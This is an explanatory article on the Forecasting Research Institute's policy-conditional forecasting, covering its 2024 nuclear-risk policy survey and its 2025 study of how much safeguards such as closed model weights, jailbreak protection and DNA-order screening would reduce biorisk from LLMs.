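# Policy-conditional forecasting at the Forecasting Research Institute

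## What a policy-conditional forecast asks and what it measures

Policy-conditional forecasting is a method for estimating how much a policy would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers ask a respondent how likely the catastrophe is, then ask again on the assumption that the policy is in place. They treat the difference as the respondent's estimate of the policy's effect. The method suits risks with little or no historical data. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers cannot compare the rate of nuclear wars with and without a given safeguard. They cannot run a trial either, so they rely on the judgment of people who know the subject or have shown that they forecast well.

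In its December 2022 launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said it aimed to fill gaps in the science of forecasting, such as how to handle very low probabilities and outcomes decades away, and to adapt forecasting to practical decisions. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, whose Good Judgment Project outperformed its competitors in a forecasting programme that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The institute's *About FRI* page now lists "conditional policy forecasts" among its lines of work, along with expert panels and new forecasting methods.

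FRI usually puts its questions to two groups, subject experts and superforecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines superforecasters as people who outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, or who showed equal skill in follow-up work by the company Good Judgment Inc. They are generalists who may start out knowing little about warheads or viruses, but they have a record of assigning good probabilities to events.

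The idea of applying forecasting talent to policies predates FRI's public launch. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that rewarding only accuracy in tournaments does too little to help prevent disasters, and proposed that top forecasters also judge measures for reducing risk. Two projects then laid the groundwork. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters to estimate threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' views much. For the "conditional trees" project of 2022–2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about nearer-term events that would change their forecast of human extinction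 from AI, and had eight superforecasters estimate that risk with and without each event (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

FRI calls a question about such an event a crux question. A policy-conditional forecast has the same form, with a policy in place of the event.

### The basic quantities

Suppose a respondent puts the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. This is her baseline, or unconditional, forecast, because she gives it without any added assumption. The researchers then ask her to assume that a secure communications network links the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and she lowers the figure to 3.75%. The new figure is a conditional forecast, and more specifically a policy-conditional forecast, because the condition is a policy.

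The relative risk is the conditional forecast divided by the baseline. Here it is 3.75 / 5 = 0.75, so the respondent expects the policy to reduce the risk by a quarter. A relative risk of 1 means the respondent expects no change, and a value above 1 means they expect the policy to increase the risk. The absolute change in risk is the baseline minus the conditional forecast, here 1.25 percentage points.

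Relative risk lets people who disagree about the size of a danger compare their views of a remedy. Another respondent might start from 1% and go down to 0.75%. His relative risk is also 0.75, so he agrees with the first respondent about how much the policy would reduce the risk proportionally, but his absolute change is 0.25 percentage points, a fifth of hers. A funder choosing between remedies for different dangers needs the absolute change.

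Readers of FRI's reports should check whether a percentage is a relative risk or a reduction in risk. In their summary, Williams and colleagues give the superforecasters' "median relative risk" for two policies as 15% and 10%. Those figures are reductions. The relative risks are 0.85 and 0.9, as the results tables correctly show.

### The effect of a policy and the news of its adoption

Someone who learns that the United States and Russia will sign an arms control treaty could lower a forecast of nuclear catastrophe for two reasons. The treaty may limit the number of weapons available. Its signing may also show that relations between the two countries have improved, and better relations would reduce the danger even if the treaty didn't limit weapons.

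Only the first is a causal effect, a change that the policy itself brings about. The second is a signal, and a government deciding whether to pursue the treaty should leave it out. If the treaty makes the two sides trust each other more once it is in force, that gain is part of its effect, but an earlier improvement that made the treaty possible is not.

Williams and colleagues gave their respondents almost exactly this example. For each policy in the nuclear survey, they asked people to consider only its causal effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world. They also asked people to assume that work on the policy would begin immediately, which left less need to explain why it was adopted. The crux questions in their earlier survey had no such restriction. Respondents forecast the risk of catastrophe as if they had learned that some event would occur by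 2030, and they could draw any inference from that news. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues caution against treating those answers as causal effects. A relative risk of 0.8 for a crux event therefore measures something different from a relative risk of 0.8 for a policy, even when the event and the policy are nearly identical.

An invented example illustrates how much this can matter. Relations between two nuclear powers are equally likely to be good or bad. The powers are more likely to sign a treaty when relations are good, and the treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% in either case.

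| Relations | Chance | Chance that the powers sign | Risk without treaty | Risk with treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 40% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Bad | 50% | 10% | 8% | 7.2% |

The powers sign a treaty in 25% of cases, and relations are good in 80% of those. The risk given a treaty is therefore 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 7.2% = 2.88%. Without a treaty, relations are good in only 40% of cases, and the risk is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.6%. The treaty cuts the risk by 10% whether relations are good or bad, but comparing 2.88% with 5.6% makes the cut look like 49%. A respondent who answered 2.88% would still have answered the plain conditional question correctly.

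The same point in symbols, with C for catastrophe, T for treaty and R for the state of relations:

P(C | T) = Σ P(C | T, R) × P(R | T)

P(C | do(T)) = Σ P(C | T, R) × P(R)

Both formulas sum over good and bad relations. The expression do(T) comes from the theory of causal inference and means that someone brings the treaty about regardless of relations. The formulas differ only in their weights. The first uses how often relations are good where a treaty exists, which is 80% of the time. The second uses how often they are good overall, which is half the time, and gives a risk of 4.5%. If someone instead prevented the treaty regardless of relations, the risk would be 5%, so the ratio is 0.9, as it should be.

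FRI divides by the baseline forecast, which already includes some chance that the policy will happen. In the example, the baseline is 4.92%, so the causal relative risk is 0.91 instead of 0.90. The difference is small for a treaty with a 25% chance. But for a policy that everyone already expects, the baseline and conditional forecasts would be the same, so a useful policy would appear to have no effect.

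A treaty can also be a sign of bad relations. If the powers in the invented example sign mainly out of fear, in 10% of the cases where relations are good and 40% of those where they are bad, the risk is 6.12% given a treaty and 4.4% given none. The treaty appears to raise the risk by 39%, though it still lowers the risk by 10% whether relations are good or bad.

Both kinds of signal appear in the nuclear survey respondents' comments on failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state would examine its own systems for ways that an accident or false alarm could lead to a launch. Some took participation by every nuclear power as a sign of better cooperation. Another respondent, asked how likely the policy was, thought that a review "would only happen if there was a serious crisis". An analyst therefore cannot correct for the signal by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

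### The same problem in prediction markets

Writers on prediction markets have argued over this for years. A conditional market takes bets on an outcome given a decision and refunds them if nobody makes that decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed comparing two such markets as advice, one on war if a country moves its troops and one on war if it does not. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, already listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

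The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compared conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers record who took a medicine without deciding who should take it. People who took the medicine may differ in other ways from those who didn't, and worlds in which a government adopts a policy may also differ in other ways from worlds in which it doesn't. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* illustrates this with a law on footwear. If the president would sign the law only after early signs of a boom, it could predict sales of Crocs even if it had no influence on them. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* works through a case in which a society that governs itself by such markets makes the wrong decision.

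Randomisation would solve the problem in principle, but governments do not decide treaties at random. If a coin toss decided whether the treaty came into force, its existence would not be evidence about relations, and the plain conditional forecast would equal the causal one.

Researchers can ask survey respondents directly for a causal effect, but a market can't pay out on one. As Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, markets can pay out only on events that people can observe, and nobody ever observes a causal effect on its own. The drawback of a survey is that respondents face no penalty if they slip back into answering the easier conditional question.

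### Can respondents keep the two apart?

There is good reason to doubt that an instruction is enough. To follow it, a respondent must imagine an odd world in which every nuclear-armed state, including North Korea and Israel, has joined a communications network, yet these states started out trusting one another no more than they do today. The task is probably easier for a policy that one government can adopt alone, such as ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, although adopting that policy would also be evidence about who governs in Washington.

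The explanations that Williams and colleagues collected show that some respondents treated a policy's adoption as a signal when making their forecasts. One described a commitment not to test as "a small signal of nuclear restraint" and lowered the forecast slightly for that reason. Others thought a joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems would reduce risk, because its adoption would indicate that the major powers were working together.

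It is harder to tell how much this moved the medians. Some items appear in both surveys, including an arms control agreement between Russia and the United States. The median expert expected the agreement to reduce risk by 20% both when it was a crux, with the signal allowed, and when it was a policy, with the signal ruled out. If these experts cared about the signal and followed the instruction, the reduction should have been larger for the crux. They may have thought the signal unimportant, or counted it both times. The comparison is inconclusive because the groups were small and different (49 experts for the crux, 25 for the policy) and the crux also covered an agreement between Russia and NATO.

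Still, someone running a survey can do more than repeat the instruction. The easiest check is to set aside the forecasts whose written explanations openly rely on the signal and see whether the median moves. This gives only a lower limit on the problem, because it misses people who don't write down their reasoning. The question can also name the likely common causes, the things that affect both the adoption of the policy and the risk. For example, a question about a test ban could ask respondents to assume that relations between the powers, their leaders and any current wars are as they would have been without the ban.

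A more thorough remedy is to make the common cause a condition too. In the invented example, the researchers would ask for four forecasts: the risk with and without a treaty when relations are good (1.8% and 2%), and the same pair when relations are bad (7.2% and 8%). The ratio is 0.9 in each pair. Both forecasts in a pair assume the same state of relations, so the treaty gives the respondent no further information about it. The question must specify relations as they stood before the treaty, because specifying them afterwards would also exclude the effect of any trust the treaty had created.

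This approach can require too many questions. Alexander, reporting conversations with FRI staff, describes a causal forecast as a combination of conditional forecasts of this kind, and notes that ten yes-or-no variables would produce 2^10, or 1,024, branches. No human panel would answer that many questions, but AI forecasters might, and FRI has begun to test how well AI forecasters distinguish conditional from causal questions. A survey of people can cover only one or two common causes per policy, which must be chosen beforehand. Any cause left out can still distort the answers.

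## Running the survey: the nuclear-risk study of 2024

FRI ran its nuclear survey with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation of nuclear-policy analysts. They interviewed a few senior experts, then surveyed a larger group twice, first about how a nuclear catastrophe might happen and then about policies that might prevent one.

### Choosing the questions

Williams and colleagues began with 14 interviews with people who had long experience of nuclear policy and lived in India, Pakistan, Russia, Australia, Japan and the United States. The interviewers asked each person for a probability of catastrophe and for scenarios that could lead to one. They also asked interviewees to imagine that their estimate had risen or fallen substantially by 2030, and to say what had happened in the world to change it. Two researchers searched the transcripts for possible crux questions and sorted these by topic.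 They drafted many questions on the most common topics, then kept those that represented the topic well, could later be settled with evidence, and added variety to the set.

The main outcome respondents forecast was whether, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Williams and colleagues chose this high threshold because they thought researchers had paid less attention to preventing the worst nuclear wars than to preventing any use of the weapons. Under this threshold, a policy that prevents a single accidental explosion would save many lives but lower the forecast only if the explosion might have led to a much larger war. Some respondents rated failsafe reviews lower for this reason, arguing that accidents contribute little to the risk of a catastrophe.

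For the second survey, the researchers drew up policies from the interviews, the first survey and proposals by organisations in the field. They chose 23 with help from Open Nuclear Network analysts and outside advisers. Everyone answered questions about six general policies. The other 17 each concerned one of four regional rivalries: China and the United States, India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, or Russia and NATO. Each respondent chose a rivalry and answered questions about three policies related to it.

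Each policy came with a description of what governments would have to do and by when. The deadlines ranged from January 2026 for the failsafe reviews to January 2030 for the communications network. A policy that starts in 2030 has four fewer years to reduce the risk before 2045 than one that starts in 2026, so the results partly reflect the dates the researchers chose.

### Recruiting and paying respondents

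The researchers emailed 514 experts directly and advertised through professional networks. They also asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met this standard, 110 completed the first survey and 109 also completed the second. Among superforecasters, 55 expressed interest, 41 completed the first survey and 39 completed both. A separate group of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

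Respondents received $250 for completing both surveys, plus $50 an hour for time beyond the first five hours, up to ten more hours. Payments averaged $525, or roughly $80,000 in total for the two main groups, before prizes for good explanations and accurate forecasts. The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the surveys and the median expert about 7.5, so some of the difference between the groups could come from effort.

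The first survey ran from March to May 2024 and the second from June to August. Besides the crux questions, which resolve in 2030, the first survey included five numerical questions that resolve in 2026, such as the number of nuclear warheads in the world and the number of deaths in the war in Ukraine during 2025. FRI does not appear to have published scores for these yet. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers early results from FRI's 2022 tournament, not this study. Respondents also predicted the experts' median answers, which gave the researchers an earlier, indirect measure of skill.

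### Removing incoherent answers

For each crux question, respondents gave the probability of the event, the risk of catastrophe if it happened and the risk if it didn't. These answers have to fit the baseline, which is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts. Suppose a respondent has a baseline of 5%, gives two rivals a 20% chance of signing an arms control agreement, and forecasts a 4% risk if they sign. Her forecast without an agreement must then be 5.25%, because 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 5.25% = 5%.

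Williams and colleagues dropped answers in which both conditional forecasts fell on the same side of the baseline, and answers that contradicted the respondent's written explanation. They removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, though 50 of the 151 respondents lost at least one. The results on relative risk leave out a larger share of the experts, covering 87 to 89 of 110 for the general crux questions on detonations and the spread of weapons, and 94 to 96 of 109 for the general policies. Two experts are missing from the policy figures because they gave a baseline of zero, and relative risk is calculated by dividing by the baseline.

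An online form could catch this kind of error while the respondent can still correct it. It could also have caught a typographical error the researchers made in a question about democracy scores. The error led people to answer the question differently, so Williams and colleagues left that question out of the results.

### The baselines and the effects of the policies

The median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of the public 10%. Williams and colleagues mostly report medians because they are easy to calculate and a few extreme answers barely affect them. But the medians hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the experts answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 18.5% or more. The middle half of superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%.

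The seminar abstract in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives the same two medians as the report. The seminar was about an article apparently drawn from the same survey. No journal version appears to have come out by December 2026.

In the first survey, wars changed the forecasts more than any other event except the use of a nuclear weapon. The median respondent in each group would roughly triple their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and would multiply their risk estimate by 2.3 if it happened. Neither summits between rivals nor a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first changed the median forecast.

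One of the six general policies is for every nuclear-armed state to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Another is a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would end the production of enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Under a third, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and would suspend the most dangerous uses.

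The table gives medians, with the middle half of answers in brackets. Absolute changes are reductions in percentage points.

| Policy | Experts: relative risk | Experts: absolute change | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 (0.49–0.90) | 0.85 (0.02–4.4) | 0.85 (0.71–0.95) | 0.10 (0.02–0.65) |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 (0.61–0.94) | 0.50 (0–2) | 0.90 (0.75–0.98) | 0.10 (0.01–0.4) |
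| AI risk assessment | 0.80 (0.60–0.96) | 0.50 (0–3) | 0.93 (0.83–0.98) | 0.04 (0.004–0.2) |
| Test ban ratified | 0.90 (0.67–1) | 0.05 (0–3) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.01 (0–0.25) |
| End of president's sole authority | 0.90 (0.75–1) | 0.10 (0–1) | 0.97 (0.83–1) | 0.02 (0–0.13) |
| Fissile material treaty signed | 0.91 (0.78–1) | 0.01 (0–2) | 0.97 (0.89–1) | 0.01 (0–0.1) |
| All six together | 0.50 (0.20–0.69) | 2.0 (0.18–5) | 0.58 (0.25–0.76) | 0.30 (0.09–1.5) |

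Ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was the only individual general policy that anyone expected to increase the risk. The policy would require the vice president and the Speaker of the House to approve a launch. Eight percent of experts and 11 percent of superforecasters thought this would make a catastrophe more likely. They argued that it would slow the United States down in a crisis and make its nuclear deterrent less credible. A few experts also thought that adopting all six policies would increase the risk, because so much change would be destabilising.

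### Why the medians do not multiply

A 25% cut in a 5% risk is 1.25 percentage points, but the experts' median absolute change for the communications network is 0.85 points. Both figures can be right. Suppose three respondents have baselines of 1%, 5% and 20%, and expect a policy to cut the risk by 50%, 25% and 2% respectively. The median baseline is 5% and the median cut is 25%. Their absolute changes are 0.5, 1.25 and 0.4 points, so the median change is 0.5 points. The correct procedure is to calculate each person's change first and then take the median.

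The gap is much wider for the fissile material treaty. A 9% cut in a 5% risk would be 0.45 percentage points, but the reported median reduction is 0.01. Since 42% of experts thought the treaty would have no effect, the median falls just above a large block of zeros. The treaty looks about as useful as ending sole authority by relative risk (0.91 against 0.90), but only a tenth as useful by absolute change. A reader who sees only one of these measures could easily misjudge which policy matters more.

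If each of the six policies removed its usual share of whatever risk the others had left, their relative risks would multiply. The experts' median relative risks for the six policies multiply to about 0.35, a larger reduction than the 0.50 they gave for all six together. This suggests that they expect the policies to overlap. For instance, a communications network and a failsafe review both guard against a launch after a false alarm, so each has less to prevent once the other is in place. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.64, but they gave 0.58 for all six together, as if the policies reinforced each other.

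That second reading is probably wrong. Williams and colleagues also averaged each respondent's relative risks across five of the policies, leaving out sole authority. The median of these averages was 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.75 for experts. The product of five positive numbers is never more than the fifth power of their average, so the five relative risks multiply to 0.37 or less for at least half of the superforecasters and to 0.24 or less for at least half of the experts. Both figures are well below the medians for the bundle, even though the bundle includes a sixth policy. Both groups therefore seem to expect the policies' effects to overlap, and the apparent reinforcement comes from multiplying medians. Anyone with the individual answers could check this by multiplying each person's relative risks and comparing the product with that person's answer for the bundle.

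The relative risks also slightly understate the policies' effects, because the baseline already includes some chance of adoption. For the communications network, the median expert put that chance at 15%. A baseline of 5% and a forecast of 3.75% with the network then imply a risk of about 5.2% without it, since 0.15 × 3.75% + 0.85 × 5.2% is about 5%. The network would therefore cut the risk by 25% relative to the baseline, but by 28% relative to not having it.

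### What $500 million would achieve

Williams and colleagues asked respondents how likely each policy was to happen, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit team received $500 million to get it adopted. The table shows the median probability without and with the money.

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
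| AI risk assessment | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Test ban ratified | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| End of president's sole authority | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Fissile material treaty signed | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |

These figures can be combined with the previous table, though the result should be treated with caution. In the experts' forecasts, spending $500 million raises the chance of a communications network by 10 percentage points, and the network lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 0.85 points. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.085 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, that would prevent 8,500 deaths on average, at about $59,000 each.

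Williams and colleagues caution against using their results in this way, mainly because of how they defined the outcome. They set the minimum for a catastrophe at ten million deaths, but a war followed by a nuclear winter could kill far more. If the typical catastrophe killed a billion people, the same calculation would give about $590 per death prevented. The researchers did not ask respondents how likely wars of different sizes were, or whether a policy would do more to prevent the largest ones. They also left out smaller nuclear attacks, which some of the policies might prevent.

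The calculation has other weaknesses. It multiplies medians from different distributions, and the result depends on which medians are used. The median expert's own estimates imply that funding would multiply the chance of a network by 1.4, which would raise 15% to 21% instead of 25%. The superforecasters' medians give a reduction of only 0.008 points, about a tenth of the experts' figure. The researchers also set the deadlines three years later when they asked about adoption, so the 25% refers to a network in place by 2033, while the 0.85 points assume one by 2030. A funder could use the answers to decide which proposals deserve a closer look, but would need a separate model of the possible wars to estimate value for money.

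### Who was missing from the survey

The survey was available only in English, and few respondents came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. Williams and colleagues were especially disappointed to have so few people with direct experience in Russia, China and the two Koreas. This shortage matters for judging a communications network that works only if the Russian, Chinese and North Korean governments respond when contacted. Most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks, and few worked in governments or armed forces.

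More experienced experts tended to expect smaller effects from the policies. Since 40% of the expert group was between 20 and 34 years old, a more senior panel might have predicted smaller effects.

The list of policies leaned towards restraint. It included proposals for the United States and Russia to give low-yield nuclear weapons a larger role, but few others that would appeal to people who think stronger arsenals deter war. The survey therefore can't show whether the policies respondents favoured would work better than the best proposals from people who hold that view.

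The regional results come from very small groups. Ten experts assessed regular high-level nuclear talks between China and the United States. Their median answers were a 25% reduction in risk and a 45% chance of adoption, which appear better than the results for any of the general policies. But the experts had chosen the topic themselves, and replacing one or two of them could have moved the medians noticeably. Williams and colleagues advise against comparing policies across regions.

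### A different design from the Carnegie Endowment

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) broke nuclear escalation into steps. At three workshops in 2024, 36 experts and forecasters considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from one threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, nuclear use by the United States and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add estimates for escalation that skipped steps.

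Estimates in the Carnegie Endowment pilot differed by many orders of magnitude, and by twenty in one of the China scenarios, partly because small disagreements multiply along a chain of steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion. FRI asked for the final probability directly and got a narrower spread, but its answers reveal less about where people disagree. The Carnegie researchers found no relationship between expertise and the estimates, whereas the median estimate from FRI's experts was five times that of its superforecasters. The two results are compatible, because a fivefold gap would be very hard to detect in a group as small as the pilot's with estimates that far apart.

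The researchers also used the step-by-step design to test policies in a different way. For each step, they calculated how much the risk of an attack on a US state would fall if that step became 1% less likely. On average, the later steps mattered most. At the second and third workshops, they told each participant which step mattered most according to that person's own estimates, and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to name one, and many of their proposals were probably ones they would have made before the exercise. Hotlines featured prominently at all three workshops, which fits with the popularity of FRI's communications network. But this doesn't provide much independent support for the 25% figure, because people may recommend hotlines out of habit.

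The Carnegie Endowment researchers acknowledged that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after training, and that requiring estimates only for consecutive steps may have encouraged people to think of escalation as a straight line. They also regretted using a different pair of countries at each workshop, which made the results hard to compare. FRI avoided that problem for its six general policies by asking everyone the same questions, but the problem remained for its regional policies.

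They advise forecasters to round heavily and show the uncertainty prominently. For the communications network, that would mean reporting that experts expect it to cut the risk by about a quarter, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 51%.

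## Estimating safeguards against a future risk: the 2025 study of AI and biological weapons

FRI's study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, dealt with a danger that was still largely hypothetical, unlike the decades-old danger in its nuclear policy survey. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gained abilities that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then asked how much certain safeguards would lower that risk.

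The researchers asked respondents to assume first that AI had a certain capability, and then that safeguards were also in place. A question that assumed only the safeguards would not have worked well, because a respondent who thinks existing models give an attacker little help will expect little benefit from restricting them, even if she would consider the same restriction essential for a more capable model.

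### Two conditions in one forecast

This design produces three forecasts, written here with E for the epidemic, C for the capability and S for the safeguards. P(E) is the baseline, P(E | C) is the risk if models have the capability, and P(E | C, S) is the risk if the safeguards are also in place. Dividing P(E | C) by P(E) gives the factor by which respondents think the capability would raise the risk. Dividing P(E | C, S) by P(E | C) gives the relative risk of the safeguards if the capability exists.

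The two conditions need different treatment. If a model passes a difficult biology test years earlier than expected, that is also evidence that AI is advancing quickly in general, and that other tools useful to an attacker may arrive soon. An estimate of the risk after such a result should include that evidence. But a person deciding whether to adopt a safeguard should ignore what its adoption would signal about other circumstances, as in the treaty example, so the ideal third forecast is P(E | C, do(S)).

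In the nuclear survey, researchers told respondents to count only causal effects. FRI mentions no such instruction in its summary memo on the biological study or in its announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Respondents may therefore have treated the safeguards partly as a signal of other conditions that affect the risk. If all the major economies pass a law on DNA orders, they may be taking biosecurity seriously in other ways or reacting to an attack that nearly succeeded.

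### The panel and the questions

FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may be more worried about the subject than other biologists, which could raise the expert medians.

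Respondents forecast the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave a baseline and then a forecast for each of 13 capability conditions. For several conditions, they had to imagine that researchers testing AI models had obtained a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. That left roughly two to three years for the capability to affect the risk and for models to improve further.

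One of these tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The condition was that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists. Two other conditions were that AI would enable 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory.

The researchers combined these last two conditions with two sets of safeguards. In the first, governments would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models closed, so nobody outside the company could download a model and run or alter it privately. The companies would also protect these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In the second, major economies would require companies that make custom synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous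 sequences.

In its list of key findings, FRI mentions only protection against jailbreaks and the screening law, and leaves out closed weights. A reader who stops there will think the forecast reduction in risk requires much less of governments than it does.

### How much of the added risk the safeguards remove

The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

| Condition | Annual risk in 2028 | Multiple of the baseline |
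|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

Only the baseline and the last two rows are relevant to the effect of the safeguards. The capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk (1.25 minus 0.3), and the safeguards remove 0.85 (1.25 minus 0.4), or about 89% of the added risk. The relative risk with safeguards is 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32, so they cut the total risk by 68%.

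Readers can easily mix the scenarios by accident. TIME reported the rise to 1.5% and the fall to 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader would naturally subtract one from the other. The resulting estimate of 92% happens to be close, but the 1.5% comes from a condition about a test and the 0.4% from one about laboratory work.

The 89% figure also assumes that the safeguards reduce only the risk that AI adds. DNA screening would also hinder an attacker who didn't use AI, so some of the reduction probably comes out of the original 0.3% risk. If the safeguards lowered that part to 0.2%, AI would still account for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4%, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the added risk. To separate the two effects, researchers need a fourth forecast of the risk with the safeguards but without the AI capability.

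As in the nuclear survey, the baseline already includes some chance that the condition will come true. Suppose a respondent holds the median views on the virology test: a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if a model matches the best team in time. If she gives that capability a 10% chance, her forecast without it must be about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. Her forecast with the capability is then about nine times her forecast without it, but only five times her baseline. She can't coherently give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already comes to 0.3%.

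FRI gives a figure of 0.4% for the two sets of safeguards together, and reports that they also brought the risk close to the baseline when AI helped only 10% of non-experts. Its summary gives no figure for either set alone, so a government that can pass a screening law but can't stop the release of open models can't tell from the 0.4% how much the law would reduce the risk.

### Agreement and disagreement on the panel

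According to FRI, the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on the capability conditions. Such agreement is unusual. The median nuclear expert's baseline was five times the median superforecaster's, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did.

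Groups can have similar medians even when the people within each group disagree widely. The error bars in FRI's chart of the experts' answers are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how precisely the median can be estimated from 46 people, and would shrink with a larger panel even if the experts disagreed just as much.

A later FRI survey gives a better idea of how much such forecasts vary. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 superforecasters and experts to a very similar question about 2028, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The equivalent range for the nuclear experts was less than 20-fold.

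### When a condition comes true

Most of the experts thought the capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent did not expect a model to match the best virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. Williams, Righetti and colleagues included the result in their paper that July. FRI also thought models had probably met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

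So models have met at least one of the 13 conditions, and probably two. The number is likely higher now, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. But there is no comparable evidence for the two influenza conditions, on which the safeguard forecasts depend, so the 0.4% describes the effect of safeguards in a situation that nobody has yet shown to exist. In a randomised trial, novices with access to mid-2025 models did no better at the main laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, though newer models might help more.

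Once a condition comes true, the forecast that assumed it should in principle replace the baseline. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models matched the virologists should move to 1.5% on learning that they had, provided she has learned nothing else that bears on the risk. Usually, she will have learned other relevant things by then.

Later evidence can change a conditional forecast considerably. Suppose a respondent believes that a model able to pass the test has a 60% chance of giving an attacker real help. She puts the annual risk at 2.3% if it does and 0.3% if it doesn't, so her forecast conditional on a model passing is 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%. After a model passes, she reads about a trial in which novices got little help from models, and she lowers the 60% to 20%. Her forecast is now 0.2 × 2.3% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.7%. This is consistent with her earlier forecast,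 which didn't take the trial into account.

There is some evidence that forecasters would not simply move to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues carried out their survey no earlier than August 2025, months after the o3 result, and the median baseline was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after respondents saw the results of the trial. The respondents were not necessarily the same people as the first panel, and some may not have known about o3. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the first panel would have changed its mind, but it does make headlines about a fivefold increase in risk hard to defend as a description of what forecasters later believed. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a much better test.

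### Objections to the study

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that access to information is only one step toward releasing a pathogen, and that researchers had neither detailed risk models nor data on how better information raises the risk across all the steps. It also concludes that the public AI models of the time added little to what was already on the internet. That second conclusion is now two years old and is weak evidence about current models. The first still applies to the 1.5% figure, because each respondent had to judge for themselves how a score on a written test would translate into attacks. The influenza conditions partly avoid this problem by assuming practical success, but finding out whether they are true requires an expensive trial.

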